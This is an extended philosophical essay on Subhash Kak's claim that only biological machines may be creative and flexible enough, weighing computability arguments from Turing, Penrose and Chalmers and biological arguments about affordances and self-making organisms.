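# Whether Only Biological Machines Can Be Creative and Flexible, and Whether to Engineer Conscious Ones

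## The argument and its terms

In December 2017 the electrical engineer Subhash Kak ended an article in The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers, by suggesting, "Perhaps it's true that only biological machines can be sufficiently creative and flexible." If so, he thought, people should, or soon will, start engineering new biological structures that are or could become conscious.

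A biological machine is a system made of living cells, such as a crow's brain or a sheet of neurons growing in a laboratory dish. Kak's suggestion belongs to an old dispute in the philosophy of mind about how much the material of a mind matters. Functionalists think that the right organization of processes is enough for a mind, whatever it runs on, while biological naturalists think that consciousness depends on properties of living systems. Kak also proposes that engineers build with living matter if it can do something that silicon can't.

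With his hedges left in, the argument runs like this:

1. Consciousness may require a self-organizing system, such as the physical structure of the brain.
2. Current machines are not systems of that kind, and nobody knows whether engineers could design one as sophisticated as a human brain.
3. Perhaps only biological machines can be creative and flexible enough.
4. So people should, or soon will, start to engineer biological structures that are or could become conscious.

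A self-organizing system is one whose structure arises and changes through the interaction of its own parts. *Seven properties of self-organization in the human brain* (2020) distinguishes such systems by the way their structure and function evolve together. In the brain's map of the hand, for example, the area of cortex devoted to a finger grows when the finger gets a lot of stimulation and shrinks when it gets little. It is less clear whether a learning program qualifies. Training changes the strengths of the connections in an artificial neural network but not the chip it runs on, and Kak doesn't say in the article which level counts.

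He doesn't define "sufficiently" either. The closest he comes to a standard is the machine he imagines at the start of the article, which drives, cooks, cleans, keeps people company and goes on dangerous missions. Those tasks demand a lot of flexibility but rather little creativity. "Should" and "soon will" also need to be kept separate, because the forecast could come true even if the advice were bad.

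The bigger difficulty is that the argument starts with consciousness, turns to creativity and flexibility, and returns to consciousness in its conclusion, so it needs a link between them. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth treats intelligence as a matter of what a system can do, and consciousness as a matter of whether being that system feels like anything. He considers them conceptually distinct, but allows that consciousness might be useful or even necessary for some forms of intelligence. Without such a link, an engineered tissue could be creative and flexible but entirely unconscious, and an engineer who wanted only creativity and flexibility would have no reason to try to make it conscious.

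### How the claim changed

Kak had been working towards this argument for twelve years. *Artificial and Biological Intelligence* (2005) concluded that machines fall short of brains in two ways. They do not self-organize recursively, as brains do when small columns of cells form larger columns, which in turn form modules and regions. They also rely on classical logic, whereas natural intelligence may depend on quantum mechanics. Kak already argued there that a computer cannot adapt flexibly when the world changes, because it has a "fixed universe of discourse". He added that any conscious machines that people did create "would be living machines".

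He thought a classical computer couldn't reorganize itself because it would soon reach a state of minimum energy and stop responding to its environment. From then on it would merely transform data according to its program. This argument now looks weaker. A Hopfield network, a simple kind of artificial neural network, is the textbook example of a system that settles into energy minima, but *Untapped Potential in Self-Optimization of Hopfield Networks* (2025) describes a version whose landscape of possible states keeps changing as the network learns. This answers the objection about settling permanently, though it doesn't produce a machine that responds to its surroundings as an animal does.

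The 2005 article also contains a qualification that Kak left out of the later versions. He pointed out that ecosystems self-organize without being self-aware, so self-organization may be necessary for consciousness but can't be sufficient. Ecosystems also consist of living things, so by his example a structure could be alive and self-organizing without being conscious.

In *The Limits to Machine Consciousness* (July 2017), Kak moved the argument from intelligence to consciousness. If consciousness depends on the recursive, self-organizing structure that makes an organism a unity, he argued, current machines lack this basis. Nobody knows whether engineers can design better ones, because there is no mathematical theory of computation for adaptive, self-organizing components. He added that perhaps only biological machines "can have such a basis", which "opens up the possibility" of engineering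 conscious biological structures.

Five months later, the article for the general public replaced "such a basis" with "creative and flexible". One can test whether a system is creative and flexible enough by observing what it does, without examining whether its structure is recursive and self-organizing. The popular version is therefore much easier to refute than the academic one, and a machine that refuted it would not refute the academic one. The ending also became stronger, changing a possibility into something that people should do or soon will.

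The July paper supplies the missing link between performance and consciousness. Kak calls awareness fundamental for self-reflection and creativity, and he argues from a classic result about what programs can decide that consciousness is not computable. He predicts that machines "will come up short in creativity tasks", but concedes that people dispute what creativity is and that some of it is inductive. The link therefore holds only for non-inductive creativity, which would be closed to machines, and Kak leaves open whether that kind exists.

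### Big-C and little-C

Kak distinguishes two notions of consciousness. "Big-C" is consciousness as a category of its own, which cannot be derived from physics. He finds it in the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics (a reading many physicists would reject) and in Vedanta, the Indian tradition in which consciousness is the basis of reality. "Little-C" is consciousness as a product of biology, just as biology is a product of chemistry and chemistry of physics. Kak associates it with neuroscience, the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics and Buddhism. Both labels are unrelated to "Big-C creativity", which *Modeling Creativity* (2014) uses for discoveries on the scale of relativity.

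Little-C covers at least two positions that philosophers distinguish. In the July paper, Kak classes it as an epiphenomenon, a by-product with no effects of its own. In the December article, he links it to the view that mental processes are identical to brain processes. On that view, a thought has whatever effects the brain process has, so it isn't an epiphenomenon. The difference matters to anyone who wants conscious machines for their creativity, because consciousness can't contribute to creativity if it is an epiphenomenon.

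Of the two notions, only little-C seems to give biology a special role, since on that view consciousness comes out of biology. But that is only a claim about where the known cases came from. A functionalist can accept it and add that the same organization in silicon would also produce consciousness. Getting from little-C to Kak's conclusion requires a further premise, that being alive matters in itself and is not just how the right organization happened to arise first.

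Big-C consciousness gives less support to the case for biology. In the July paper, Kak makes its manifestation depend on structure and modes of processing, and he gives no reason why the structure has to be alive, although he does say that consciousness in this sense "requires brains to become real". In any case, engineers could not produce big-C consciousness. At most they could build something in which it would manifest.

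Kak takes his evidence about creativity to support big-C. He cites the dreams or visions that supposedly led Elias Howe to the sewing machine and August Kekulé to the structure of benzene, and above all the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who left several thousand formulas without proofs and said that a goddess had revealed them to him in his sleep. The doubt about machine creativity therefore comes from big-C, but the special place of living tissue comes, if from anywhere, from little-C. The Ramanujan case is also weaker than Kak makes it, because it shows only that nobody knows how Ramanujan found his formulas. People often come up with new combinations of ideas unconsciously, and a process can stay hidden from the person in whose brain it runs. The version of the argument worth judging is probably little-C plus the extra premise about life, since building with tissue might then achieve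 something.

### What the words mean

*Substrate* is the physical material and structure in which a process runs, such as neurons or silicon chips. Two people can play the same game of chess on a wooden board or on their phones, but a film of a log fire does not heat a room. Much of the dispute about conscious machines is over whether consciousness is more like chess, which can run on different substrates, or more like fire, which depends on its substrate.

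*Flexibility* is the ability to cope with situations that neither design nor earlier learning provided for. The everyday test is to make a cup of coffee in a stranger's kitchen, an example that appears in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet. He uses "flexibility" for handling a broad category of tasks, including situations that a system's creators could not have foreseen. He also points out that a situation may be new to the system but familiar to its developer, who built in the answer beforehand. A fair comparison of brains with machines therefore needs situations that are new to both the system and its developer, since otherwise the developer may have done the adapting.

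*Creativity* is the production of things that are new and valuable. There is no agreed definition, as *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021) acknowledges, but most work on computers and creativity starts from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, she requires creative ideas or artefacts to be new, surprising and valuable. "New" can mean new to history or only new to the person. A twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve has been creative, although Shakespeare made the comparison first. Boden thinks newness to the person is what matters for understanding how creativity works.

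Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, distinguishes three kinds:

- Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way. A cartoonist who draws a politician as a newt is doing it, and so is a physicist who compares the atom to the solar system.
- Exploratory creativity finds new things within an established style of thinking, which Boden calls a conceptual space. Writing a new limerick is an example. So, by analogy, is turning off the motorway onto a side road that was on the map all along.
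- Transformational creativity changes the rules of the space, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. A cook who drops the rule that dessert must be sweet is doing this in a small way.

Boden's main case of transformation is Kekulé's benzene, one of the cases in which Kak sees something beyond computation. Chemists took organic molecules to be strings of carbon atoms. In Boden's account, Kekulé changed this rule by allowing the string to close into a ring, which opened up a new field of chemistry. Her explanation doesn't depend on a dream, though she doesn't rule one out. It also lends itself to programming. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) turns her three kinds of creativity into three operations: changing the source from which a solution draws its structure, changing the candidate solution under fixed rules, and changing the rules.

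Boden admits that there is no sharp line between exploring a space and transforming it, because any change of rule, however trivial, permits something new. That makes "sufficiently creative" even harder to define. It also isn't obvious which kind of creativity is hardest for a machine. In 2009 Boden thought that computers had most trouble with the combinational kind, the easiest for people, because good combinations draw on associations built up over a lifetime. Kak presumably has the transformational kind in mind, but in 2015 Boden counted self-organization itself as a form of transformational creativity (*Untapped Potential in Self-Optimization of Hopfield Networks* takes up the point). On that reading, the claims that machines don't self-organize and that they can't be creative overlap, so evidence against one is partly evidence against the other.

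*Consciousness* is subjective experience. Seth follows the philosopher Thomas Nagel in saying that a being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being. Even hearing a refrigerator hum is a conscious experience, but a microphone that records the hum presumably has none. Kak opens his article with a narrower notion, that of a machine "aware of itself and its surroundings". It is narrower because a bat, for example, may well have experiences without any thoughts about itself.

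*Sentience* is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as a toothache or a warm bath. Seth avoids the word because some researchers use it for mere responsiveness to signals, which doesn't imply any feeling. By that definition, a thermostat almost counts as sentient. A laboratory's claim to have made "sentient" neurons could therefore have either meaning.

### Only, best, or the only one known to have worked

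Kak's sentence can carry three claims of very different strength.

The strongest claim is that only a living system could ever be creative and flexible enough. A single non-living machine that reached the required level would refute it, and so would a proof that such a machine is possible. Once people had agreed on the level, they could see whether a machine was creative and flexible enough, but they could not settle whether it was conscious, because there is no agreed test for consciousness. Supporting the claim is much harder than refuting it, since what machines have failed to do so far is little evidence of what they can do.

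Kak's own 2005 article shows how quickly such lists become outdated. He described an experiment in which the psychologist Richard Herrnstein showed pigeons 80 photographs of natural scenes, half of them with trees, and rewarded the birds for pecking when they saw a tree. The pigeons learned the distinction before they had seen all the slides, an ability Kak called "impossible for any machine to match". By 2019, Chollet was using a program that tells cats from dogs in photographs it has never seen as his standard example of the lowest grade of generalization.

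A more moderate claim is that other routes may exist but biology is the best one, because living tissue would get there sooner, more cheaply, with less energy or more reliably. Refuting this takes a comparison in which another route does as well or better on the chosen measure, not just a successful silicon machine, so anyone making the claim has to name the measure first. Kak names none, yet his practical advice depends on roughly this claim. If tissue is the best way to get something worth having, there is a case for working with it, whether or not it is the only way.

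The weakest claim is the historical one that biology is the only route known to have worked. Refuting it would take an actual non-biological success, not just an argument that machines could be creative in principle. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet made this kind of claim about systems that can handle entirely new tasks across a wide range of domains, writing that biological intelligence was the only example "at this time".

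Even where the historical claim holds, it supports Kak's proposal less than it appears to. Human brains became creative and flexible through evolution, followed by years of growing up in a body among other people. Neurons in a dish share little with those brains except the material. The human brain is proof that evolved, embodied brains work, but an engineer would still have to show that engineered tissue does.

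### The questions to settle

Facts about machines come first, because the practical case for tissue loses most of its force if computers can already do what Kak thought they could not. Whether consciousness needs living matter is a separate matter, and a reader could side with Kak on one and against him on the other. Questions of permission come last, since they depend on what is being made and on how likely it is to feel anything. Someone judging the argument would have to ask, in this order:

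1. Is there anything in creativity that no computation could produce?
2. Can only organisms find new uses for the things around them?
3. How creative and how flexible are computers when people measure them?
4. Does consciousness need living matter, or only the right organization?
5. If engineers did build with living cells, what should they build, and for what purpose?
6. What have living neurons in the laboratory actually learned to do?
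7. How could anyone tell whether an engineered tissue was conscious?
8. May people make a tissue that might be, and who has to consent and keep watch?

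## Testing the claim that creativity cannot be computed

### Lovelace and Turing on originality

Ada Lovelace raised a doubt long before Kak did, in her 1843 *Notes by the Translator*, which accompanied her translation of an article on the Analytical Engine. Charles Babbage designed this mechanical computer, which was controlled by punched cards, but never finished it. Lovelace wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything", but that it could do whatever people knew how to order it to do.

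Lovelace warned readers against exaggerated hopes for the Analytical Engine, but she had large hopes for it herself. She thought it might compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations between musical pitches in a form it could work on. People could also make up arbitrary mathematical laws and have the engine work out numbers that nobody would otherwise have thought of computing, though she expected this to be little more than "a kind of philosophical amusement". She therefore accepted that the engine could produce new results, but not that it could find a mathematical truth its users hadn't set it to work out.

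The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) answered Ada Lovelace partly by questioning whether people are original. He wrote that nobody can be certain their own original work didn't simply grow from a seed planted by teaching, or follow from well-known general principles. If causes like these ruled out originality, people might not be original either. He also reported that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had been careless in calculating what they would do. He expected critics to reply that the surprise was a creative act of his own, and answered that being surprised by a person or a book takes just as much of a creative act.

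Surprise alone is weak evidence of creativity, since a blown fuse can surprise an engineer. Turing had a better point about why people expect machines not to surprise them. They assume that anyone who knows a set of facts also knows all their consequences, so working them out adds nothing. By that reasoning, a child who had learned the axioms of geometry would already know Pythagoras's theorem.

Turing also considered machines that learn. The teacher of such a machine will often have little idea what is going on inside it, so he found it odd to insist that the machine does only what people know how to order it to do. On Lovelace's view, an ordinary machine is like a piano string that sounds when struck and then falls silent. Some human minds are more like an atomic pile above its critical size, because one idea sets off a whole theory. Turing asked whether a machine could be like that too,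 and admitted that the comparison was not an argument. Measurement can show how far machines have come since then, for instance in mathematics. Showing that they can never be like such a mind would require a limit that applies to every possible program, and mathematicians do know of limits that general.

### What no program can decide

A computation is a process that follows fixed rules step by step, as in long division. In the 1930s Turing described a simple imaginary machine that carries out such processes. A Turing machine has an endless tape of cells, with one symbol in each, and a head that sits over one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a limited number of states. At each step, it follows the rule that a table lists for its current state and the symbol under the head. The rule specifies what the head writes, whether it moves left or right, and which state comes next. For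 some combinations of state and symbol, the rule is to halt.

As far as anyone knows, a Turing machine can do every calculation that a person could do by following rules with pencil and paper. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can imitate any other Turing machine given a description of it. Ordinary computers are universal too, apart from their limited memory. Any limit on what Turing machines can do therefore applies to every computer, however fast.

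Some programs stop and others run forever. For example, a program could search for positive whole numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* greater than 2, such that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ. It would try one combination after another and stop when it found one that worked. If it ran for a year without success, nobody could tell from this whether it would succeed later. It will never stop, because no such combination exists. This is Fermat's last theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove.

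The halting problem is to find a single method that gives the right answer for every program and every input: will this program eventually stop? Turing proved that no program can do this. The proof supposes that there is such a program and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose that a program H always gets the answer right. Its input is the text of any program together with the data for that program. H prints "halts" or "runs forever" and then stops.
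2. Use H to write another program, D. The input to D is the text of a program, and D uses H to find out what that program would do with its own text as data.
3. If H prints "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If H prints "runs forever", D stops.
4. Now run D on its own text. If H prints that D halts, D loops forever. If H prints that D runs forever, D halts.

H is wrong either way, so no such program can exist. A program can still give the right answer for a great many other programs, just not for all of them. The proof also doesn't show that it is hard for a program to stop.

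### Kak's halting argument

In the July 2017 paper, Kak draws a parallel between consciousness and the halting problem. He defines consciousness informally, as a privileged state in which the mind's processes halt and their contents register. The argument then goes like this:

1. Unless they are asleep or in a coma, people can enter this state at any time, whatever their minds were doing before.
2. So a conscious mind can halt from any starting point.
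3. Halting on arbitrary input "is impossible from a computability point of view".
4. Consciousness is therefore not computable.

The third step is false, as a small change to the Fermat search shows. Add a timer that stops the search after ten seconds and saves the numbers it has reached. The program now halts wherever it starts. A phone does something similar when an incoming call interrupts a game. The timer doesn't determine whether the search would ever have ended by itself, which no program can determine in general, but people also interrupt tasks without knowing whether they would ever have finished.

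Kak could repair the argument if people could tell, for every program, whether it would halt. He doesn't claim that they can, and the long time it took to prove that the Fermat search never halts gives little reason to think so.

His definition is also a problem because "register" can mean two things. If it means that the system merely stores a record of the contents, the program with the timer qualifies. If it means that someone experiences them, he needs a reason to think that no computation could produce experience, and facts about halting don't provide one.

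### Penrose's argument from Gödel

The physicist Roger Penrose starts from a more promising ability, seeing that a mathematical statement is true. He set out his argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and developed it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The neurophysiologist John Eccles, commenting on the earlier book, picked out Penrose's claim that the hallmark of consciousness is an ability to "divine (or intuit) truth from falsity (and beauty from ugliness!)". The ability to tell beauty from ugliness would be relevant to creativity, but Penrose's argument is only about mathematical truth.

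The claim depends on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms plus rules for deriving theorems, precise enough for a computer to apply. The system is sound if it proves only truths. For any formal system F that covers basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct an arithmetical sentence, G(F), that amounts to "F cannot prove this sentence". If F proved G(F), G(F) would be false. So if F is sound, it cannot prove G(F), and G(F) is true. Anyone who knows that F is sound therefore also knows a truth that F can't prove.

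The simpler version of Penrose's argument applies this to mathematicians:

1. Suppose that a sound formal system F captures all the mathematical truths that people can recognise.
2. Suppose also that people can recognise that F is sound.
3. Then they can recognise that G(F) is true.
4. F cannot prove G(F), so F doesn't capture everything that they can recognise.

Both suppositions can't be true. Penrose concludes that mathematicians are not using an algorithm that they could know to be sound.

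The philosopher David Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, accepts this conclusion but thinks it harmless. A program that captured human reasoning might be as complicated as the brain, so nobody should expect to see by reading it that it never goes wrong. Penrose had argued that people would find each of its axioms true and each of its rules valid. Chalmers replies that a simulation of a brain would take in a statement and eventually output "yes" or "no", and wouldn't look like a list of axioms. A logician could convert it into axioms and rules, but the rules might be about as complicated as the original program.

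Turing had argued more briefly, forty years earlier, that logicians had proved machines have limits, while people had only asserted that the human intellect has none. He added that finding a question one machine can't answer doesn't show that a person is superior to all machines, because another machine may be able to answer it.

In a reply to nine critics, Penrose (1996) concedes that people might be following an algorithm that they could never know to be sound, but finds this hard to believe. He says mathematicians think they understand their reasons and are not obeying rules too complicated for anyone to grasp. He also argues that natural selection could have favoured a general capacity for understanding, which he takes to be non-computable, but hardly a specialised program for subtle questions in mathematical logic. Such questions played no part in the selection of our remote ancestors.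 This evolutionary argument seems weak, because a general capacity for reasoning would have been useful to those ancestors even if it was computable, and their descendants could have applied it to mathematics later.

### The argument from "I am F"

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains an argument that doesn't require anyone to inspect F and find it sound. In his reply, Penrose complains that almost none of his critics had dealt with it. A mathematician is to reason as follows:

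1. Suppose that I am F, meaning that F captures every method of proof open to human beings.
2. I trust those methods, so F must be sound. So must F′, which is F plus the assumption "I am F".
3. It follows that G(F′) is true and that F′ cannot prove it.
4. But I have just worked out that G(F′) is true if I am F, and F′ should contain everything that I can work out from that assumption.
5. So I am not F, whichever system F may be.

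Chalmers, unlike the other critics, found no obvious flaw in this argument. He came to think that the problem is the second step, where the mathematician is certain that human reasoning is sound. Adapting a result that the logician Daryl McCullough had pointed out to him, he shows that such certainty leads to a contradiction even without F.

Write B(A) for "the reasoner believes A". The reasoner can do arithmetic and simple logic, and whenever it can assert something, it can also assert that it believes it. It is also certain that it never believes a contradiction. With Gödel's technique one can construct a sentence G that is equivalent to "not B(G)", so that G amounts to "the reasoner doesn't believe G". Then:

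1. The reasoner works out that if it believed G, it would believe a contradiction, namely that it both does and doesn't believe G.
2. It is certain that it believes no contradictions, so it concludes that it doesn't believe G.
3. This conclusion is equivalent to G, so now it believes G.
4. By the first step, it believes a contradiction.

The contradiction would also arise for a mind whose thinking was not computable, so giving up the idea that people are computers wouldn't remove it. Chalmers would instead give up the idea that people can know beyond all doubt that they are sound, though they may well be.

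Penrose answers by restricting the reasoner to claims that some particular Turing machine never halts, such as the one that runs the Fermat search. G is not a claim of this kind, so the contradiction doesn't arise. His example is a reasoner that judges all such claims correctly and believes, without contradiction, that it does. No computer could be that reasoner, because it would have solved the halting problem.

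This shows that a reasoner can trust itself without paradox, but not that human mathematicians *know* their methods are sound. They may have excellent grounds for trusting those methods but no guarantee. In that case, the mathematician has good reason to believe G(F′) but has not proved it, and F only had to capture what people can prove. The argument probably fails here, though less obviously than the simpler version does.

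### Mathematicians make mistakes

Critics have also objected that human mathematicians are not sound in practice. Turing thought people give too many wrong answers themselves to take much pleasure in a machine's mistakes. Penrose replies that mathematical errors are correctable. For example, Alfred Kempe's failed proof that four colours are enough for any map contained an important ingredient of the successful proof of 1976. Penrose is interested in what people can recognise in principle, given enough time and perseverance. He also warns scientists against calling mathematical reasoning fundamentally unsound, because nearly all detailed science relies on it.

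This is a fair answer to anyone whose whole argument rests on human error. Chalmers's doesn't, and he grants that people have a sound underlying competence. But the fact that people can correct their errors doesn't show what kind of process corrects them. Penrose allows that it may seem reasonable to think of actual mathematicians as computational even if the ideal they strive for is not. He then asks how such mathematicians could get anywhere near that ideal.

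Mathematicians might approach Penrose's ideal piecemeal, much as a program can approach a full answer to the halting problem. The program runs all other programs side by side, for longer and longer, and lists each one that stops. The list never contains a mistake, and every program that halts eventually appears on it. The program never finishes, and it can't determine which of the remaining programs will run forever, but it keeps getting closer to an answer that no computation can give in full.

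Most scholars reject the argument from Gödel. Even if it worked, it would show only that people have a non-computable ability to recognise certain mathematical truths. Someone would still have to show that writing a limerick or designing a sewing machine requires the same ability.

### Sudden insight

Kak's stories about Howe, Kekulé and Ramanujan come closer to what most people mean by creativity. In The Conversation, Kak uses the supposed dreams of Howe and Kekulé to illustrate some scholars' view that the creative moment does not come at the end of a "deliberate computation". Ramanujan's formulas come from a notebook that lay forgotten for about fifty years before its publication in 1988.

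If the stories are accurate, they are evidence against the theory that all creative thought is deliberate. But a process can be a computation even if the thinker is unaware of it. For example, people can't say how they recognise a friend's face, yet a phone recognises its owner's face by computation.

Turing put a small program on the Manchester computer that took in a sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds. It used only 1,000 units of storage, yet he defied anyone to learn enough from the outputs to predict the result for an untried number. Someone who saw only the outputs might find them as baffling as Ramanujan's formulas, although a short set of rules produced them all. Ramanujan was not an outside observer of his own mind, but he couldn't watch his neurons at work either.

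The stories also come from a biased sample, because people retell the dreams that led to discoveries and don't collect the ones that gave chemists the wrong structure. The same problem applies to the numerical coincidences in the history of science that Kak calls "probabilistically next to impossible". We can't judge how unlikely a lucky guess is without knowing how many other guesses people made.

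A record of discoveries cannot by itself show that the process behind them was not computable, because for every finite list of formulas there is a program that prints it. The philosopher Tim Maudlin similarly argued against Penrose that a person's total output is finite, so some program could reproduce it. Penrose found this unreasonable, since whoever put the correct answers into the program would have needed understanding to find them. He has a point, because a program that merely prints Ramanujan's formulas doesn't explain how Ramanujan found them, but the understanding could still be computable. For Ramanujan's notebook to count as evidence, someone would have to say what a non-computable process would have put in it that a hidden computation would not, which Kak doesn't attempt.

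### From physics to biology

If Penrose is right, something physical happens in the brain that no computer can even simulate. Current quantum mechanics wouldn't explain this, since a quantum computer can't compute anything that an ordinary computer couldn't compute with enough time and memory. Penrose therefore expects a new, non-computable theory that unites the quantum and classical levels of physics, though he admits that nobody has discovered it yet. In *Shadows of the Mind*, he suggests that the process takes place in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells.

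Such a theory might explain what people can do, but Chalmers doubts that it would explain why they feel anything. It is no clearer why quantum processes in microtubules should give rise to consciousness than why computations should. He also separates what it takes to simulate a brain's physical activity from what it takes to produce consciousness. Someone could hold that a computer can reproduce everything a creative person does and still not be conscious.

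A non-computable physical process also wouldn't have to be biological. The laws of physics apply to all matter, so an engineer who understood the process might reproduce it in a device without cells. Ruling that out would require the further premise that only living cells can start or sustain the process. Finding it in microtubules wouldn't establish that premise, just as finding that fireflies glow doesn't establish that only insects can produce light.

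Kak bases his claim about biology on a separate premise about self-organization, not on the halting argument. A theorem about programs can't show that only organisms have the right structure. The evidence would have to be something that organisms do and machines cannot, and one candidate is finding new uses for the things around them.

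## Testing the claim that only organisms find new uses for things

*How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022) makes the strongest biological argument that machines cannot improvise. In one of its examples, somebody fixes a leaking ceiling by wrapping a cork in a wax-soaked rag, stuffing it into the hole and securing it with duct tape. Nobody made corks or rags for mending ceilings, so the repair depends on noticing what they can do beyond their intended uses.

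Such a use is an affordance, something that an object or a place offers to a particular agent. The psychologist James Gibson proposed the concept in 1966. A step affords climbing to an adult but perhaps not to a baby, so an affordance depends on the agent's abilities and goals as well as on the object. Roli and colleagues argue as follows:

1. The uses of an object are indefinite in number, and nobody can list them in advance.
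2. They have no order, and nobody can deduce one use from another.
3. An algorithm works by deduction, in a space of possibilities that somebody has defined for it.
4. So an algorithm cannot find a use that wasn't already in that space, at least implicitly.
5. Organisms do find such uses. They make and maintain themselves, which gives them goals of their own, and the things around them matter to those goals.
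6. So no algorithm can do everything that an organism does.

They conclude that no program can have general intelligence, even if it controls a robot. This goes further than Kak, who wrote "perhaps". They also say that all organisms have the ability, though bacteria probably have it in a much more limited sense.

### Cracking a coconut with an engine block

An engine block is there to help drive a car. It can also serve as a tractor chassis or a paperweight, hold bottles of wine in its cylinders, or crack coconuts with its corners. The number of uses is indefinite in the sense that nobody can know them all beforehand, not that it is infinite. Some uses depend on things that don't exist yet. Kauffman and Roli (2023) point out in *A third transition in science?* that nobody in 1690 could have used a screwdriver to short an electrical connection.

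The uses also have no natural order. Cracking coconuts doesn't come after holding down paper the way five comes after four. A paperweight only has to be heavy, so someone who knew the block only as a paperweight would have no reason to think about its hard, sharp corners.

Roli and colleagues admit that a planning program could work out how to crack the coconut if it started with the premises that the block has rigid, sharp corners, that breakable things break when they hit such corners, and that coconuts are breakable. But they say the use would then already be in the premises, so the program wouldn't have discovered anything.

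They also imagine a robot that is trying to break open some coconuts and has an engine block that it uses as a paperweight. Throwing the coconuts against the wall doesn't work. While moving about at random, the robot might bump into the block and register that it is hard and sharp. It might also find that it can push the block to the left. But it would have no way to tell that the first discovery will help and the second won't. If the solution takes several steps, the robot gets no sign of progress until a coconut breaks, so it could succeed only by luck.

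People face the same difficulty as the robot. Someone who has never opened a coconut also gets no reward for a partial solution. General knowledge about shells and hard edges helps, and the argument doesn't show that a program can't learn that.

The premise about deduction is also weaker than it looks, because nobody needs to deduce one use from another. Both uses follow from the block's weight, shape and hardness, together with what somebody wants done. A person could write down the planner's three short pieces of information without thinking of an engine block as a kitchen tool, so a program that combined them would have found a use that nobody listed.

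A defender could answer that somebody still had to decide which properties to write down. The right way to divide up the world depends on the purpose. For example, a car consists of an engine, wheels and so on to someone who wants to drive, but it is mostly a hot surface to someone who wants to fry eggs. Roli and colleagues compare a program's possibilities to LEGO bricks, which people can combine in countless ways, but only as the bricks allow. If the builder also has sticky tape and a cutter, nobody can list all the possible pieces.

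This is a good objection to a program whose smallest unit is the brick. But a program that represented the plastic's shape and strength at every point could try cuts its author never thought of. Its possibilities would still be limited, but not to a list of uses.

### How organisms get their goals

Why should organisms do any better than programs? The answer that Roli and colleagues give begins with autopoiesis, or self-making, a term from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. An autopoietic system keeps producing and assembling its own parts. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, describes how a single cell does it:

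- The cell's metabolism makes proteins, fats and the building blocks of DNA.
- The proteins fold into working shapes, but only in the right fluid, so the cell has to regulate the fluid inside it.
- To regulate the fluid, the cell moves substances in and out through its membrane. This takes a membrane and transport proteins, which the cell has to make and assemble in the first two steps.

Each process needs what the others produce. This pattern is called organizational closure, and it is defined in terms of constraints. A constraint steers a process without changing while it does so, as an enzyme steers a chemical reaction or a blood vessel steers the flow of blood. A system has organizational closure if each of its constraints needs at least one of the others to be produced, and helps to produce at least one of the others. The system still needs food and energy from outside, so it isn't sealed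 off. A candle flame also organizes itself and keeps going while it has fuel, but it lacks organizational closure because it doesn't make its own wick.

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen reached a similar idea through mathematics, in work he began in the 1950s. In his diagram of an organism, everything that makes something is itself made by the organism. A factory's machines, by contrast, usually come from other factories.

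Jaeger derives an organism's goals from its self-making:

1. A living thing has to keep doing physical work, or it falls apart.
2. It does this work because of the way it is organized, and nobody told it to. Staying alive is therefore a goal that comes from within.
3. To stay alive, it has to act in ways that suit its surroundings. A bacterium, for example, swims towards food.
4. So some things are good for it and others bad, and it can tell what is relevant to it.

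A program doesn't have to do anything to keep existing. Someone can store it, delete it and load it again, and it will work as well as before. Its goals come from the people who wrote or trained it.

None of this requires consciousness. Roli and colleagues attribute choice to all living things, including those without a nervous system, and Jaeger's notion of agency requires neither cognition nor intention. If their argument succeeded, it would support Kak's claim about flexibility but not his inference from flexibility to consciousness.

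Jaeger is right that a cell, unlike a program on a disk, has something to lose. But it is less clear that the cell's goals come from within. Jaeger notes that some organisms sacrifice themselves for offspring or relatives, and explains this by natural selection. A bacterium didn't choose the goal of finding food either. Selection produced that goal over many generations, much as programmers gave a chess program the goal of checkmate.

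I also doubt that the source of a goal has much to do with finding the means. Having my own goals explains why I would bother to open a coconut, but it doesn't explain how I would think of using the engine block. I could still think of that if the goal came from a neighbour who asked me to open the coconut.

Roli and colleagues would reply that goals and means develop together. Acting changes what an agent notices, which may change what it wants. For example, a cook who burns the sugar may decide to make caramel. This is a reason to expect more variety from an agent that can change its goals, but it doesn't show that an agent with a fixed goal can't find a new use for something.

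### Uses that nobody listed

Evolution finds new uses without having any goals. Kauffman and Roli explain that many palaeontologists think the swim bladder of fish developed from a lung. Water got into the lungs of some fish, leaving a sac of air and water that could help the fish stay at a certain depth. Similarly, feathers provided warmth before they were used for flight. Kauffman and Roli count these new uses as affordances too, and say that "blind" variation and natural selection can exploit them without a mind.

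This makes the robot's reliance on chance look like less of an obstacle. The mutations that helped turn a lung into a swim bladder arose by chance, not because a swim bladder would be useful, and selection kept what worked. A program can also produce variations, test them and keep what works.

A defender could say that natural selection works on organisms, which already make themselves. Roli and colleagues do hold that truly open-ended evolution needs such organisms. But the defender would have to explain what self-making adds beyond supplying the variants and being what selection acts on.

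The fact that nobody can list the uses also doesn't show that no algorithm can generate them. A short program can print every possible string of letters and spaces, starting with the shortest. It would eventually print every use of an engine block that anyone could describe in English, without starting from a list of uses.

Such a program is useless because it can't tell a good idea from gibberish. The hard part is recognizing a use, which means trying it out or predicting what would happen. A program might turn out to be bad at this, but the fact that uses are indefinite and unordered doesn't show that it must be.

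Roli and colleagues anticipate the objection that a machine-learning program can find patterns nobody specified, so it might also find new uses for things. They reply that the program's possibilities are still implicit in its algorithm and training set-up. Its designers also provide the function that measures success, even if that function rewards something as general as coordinated movement.

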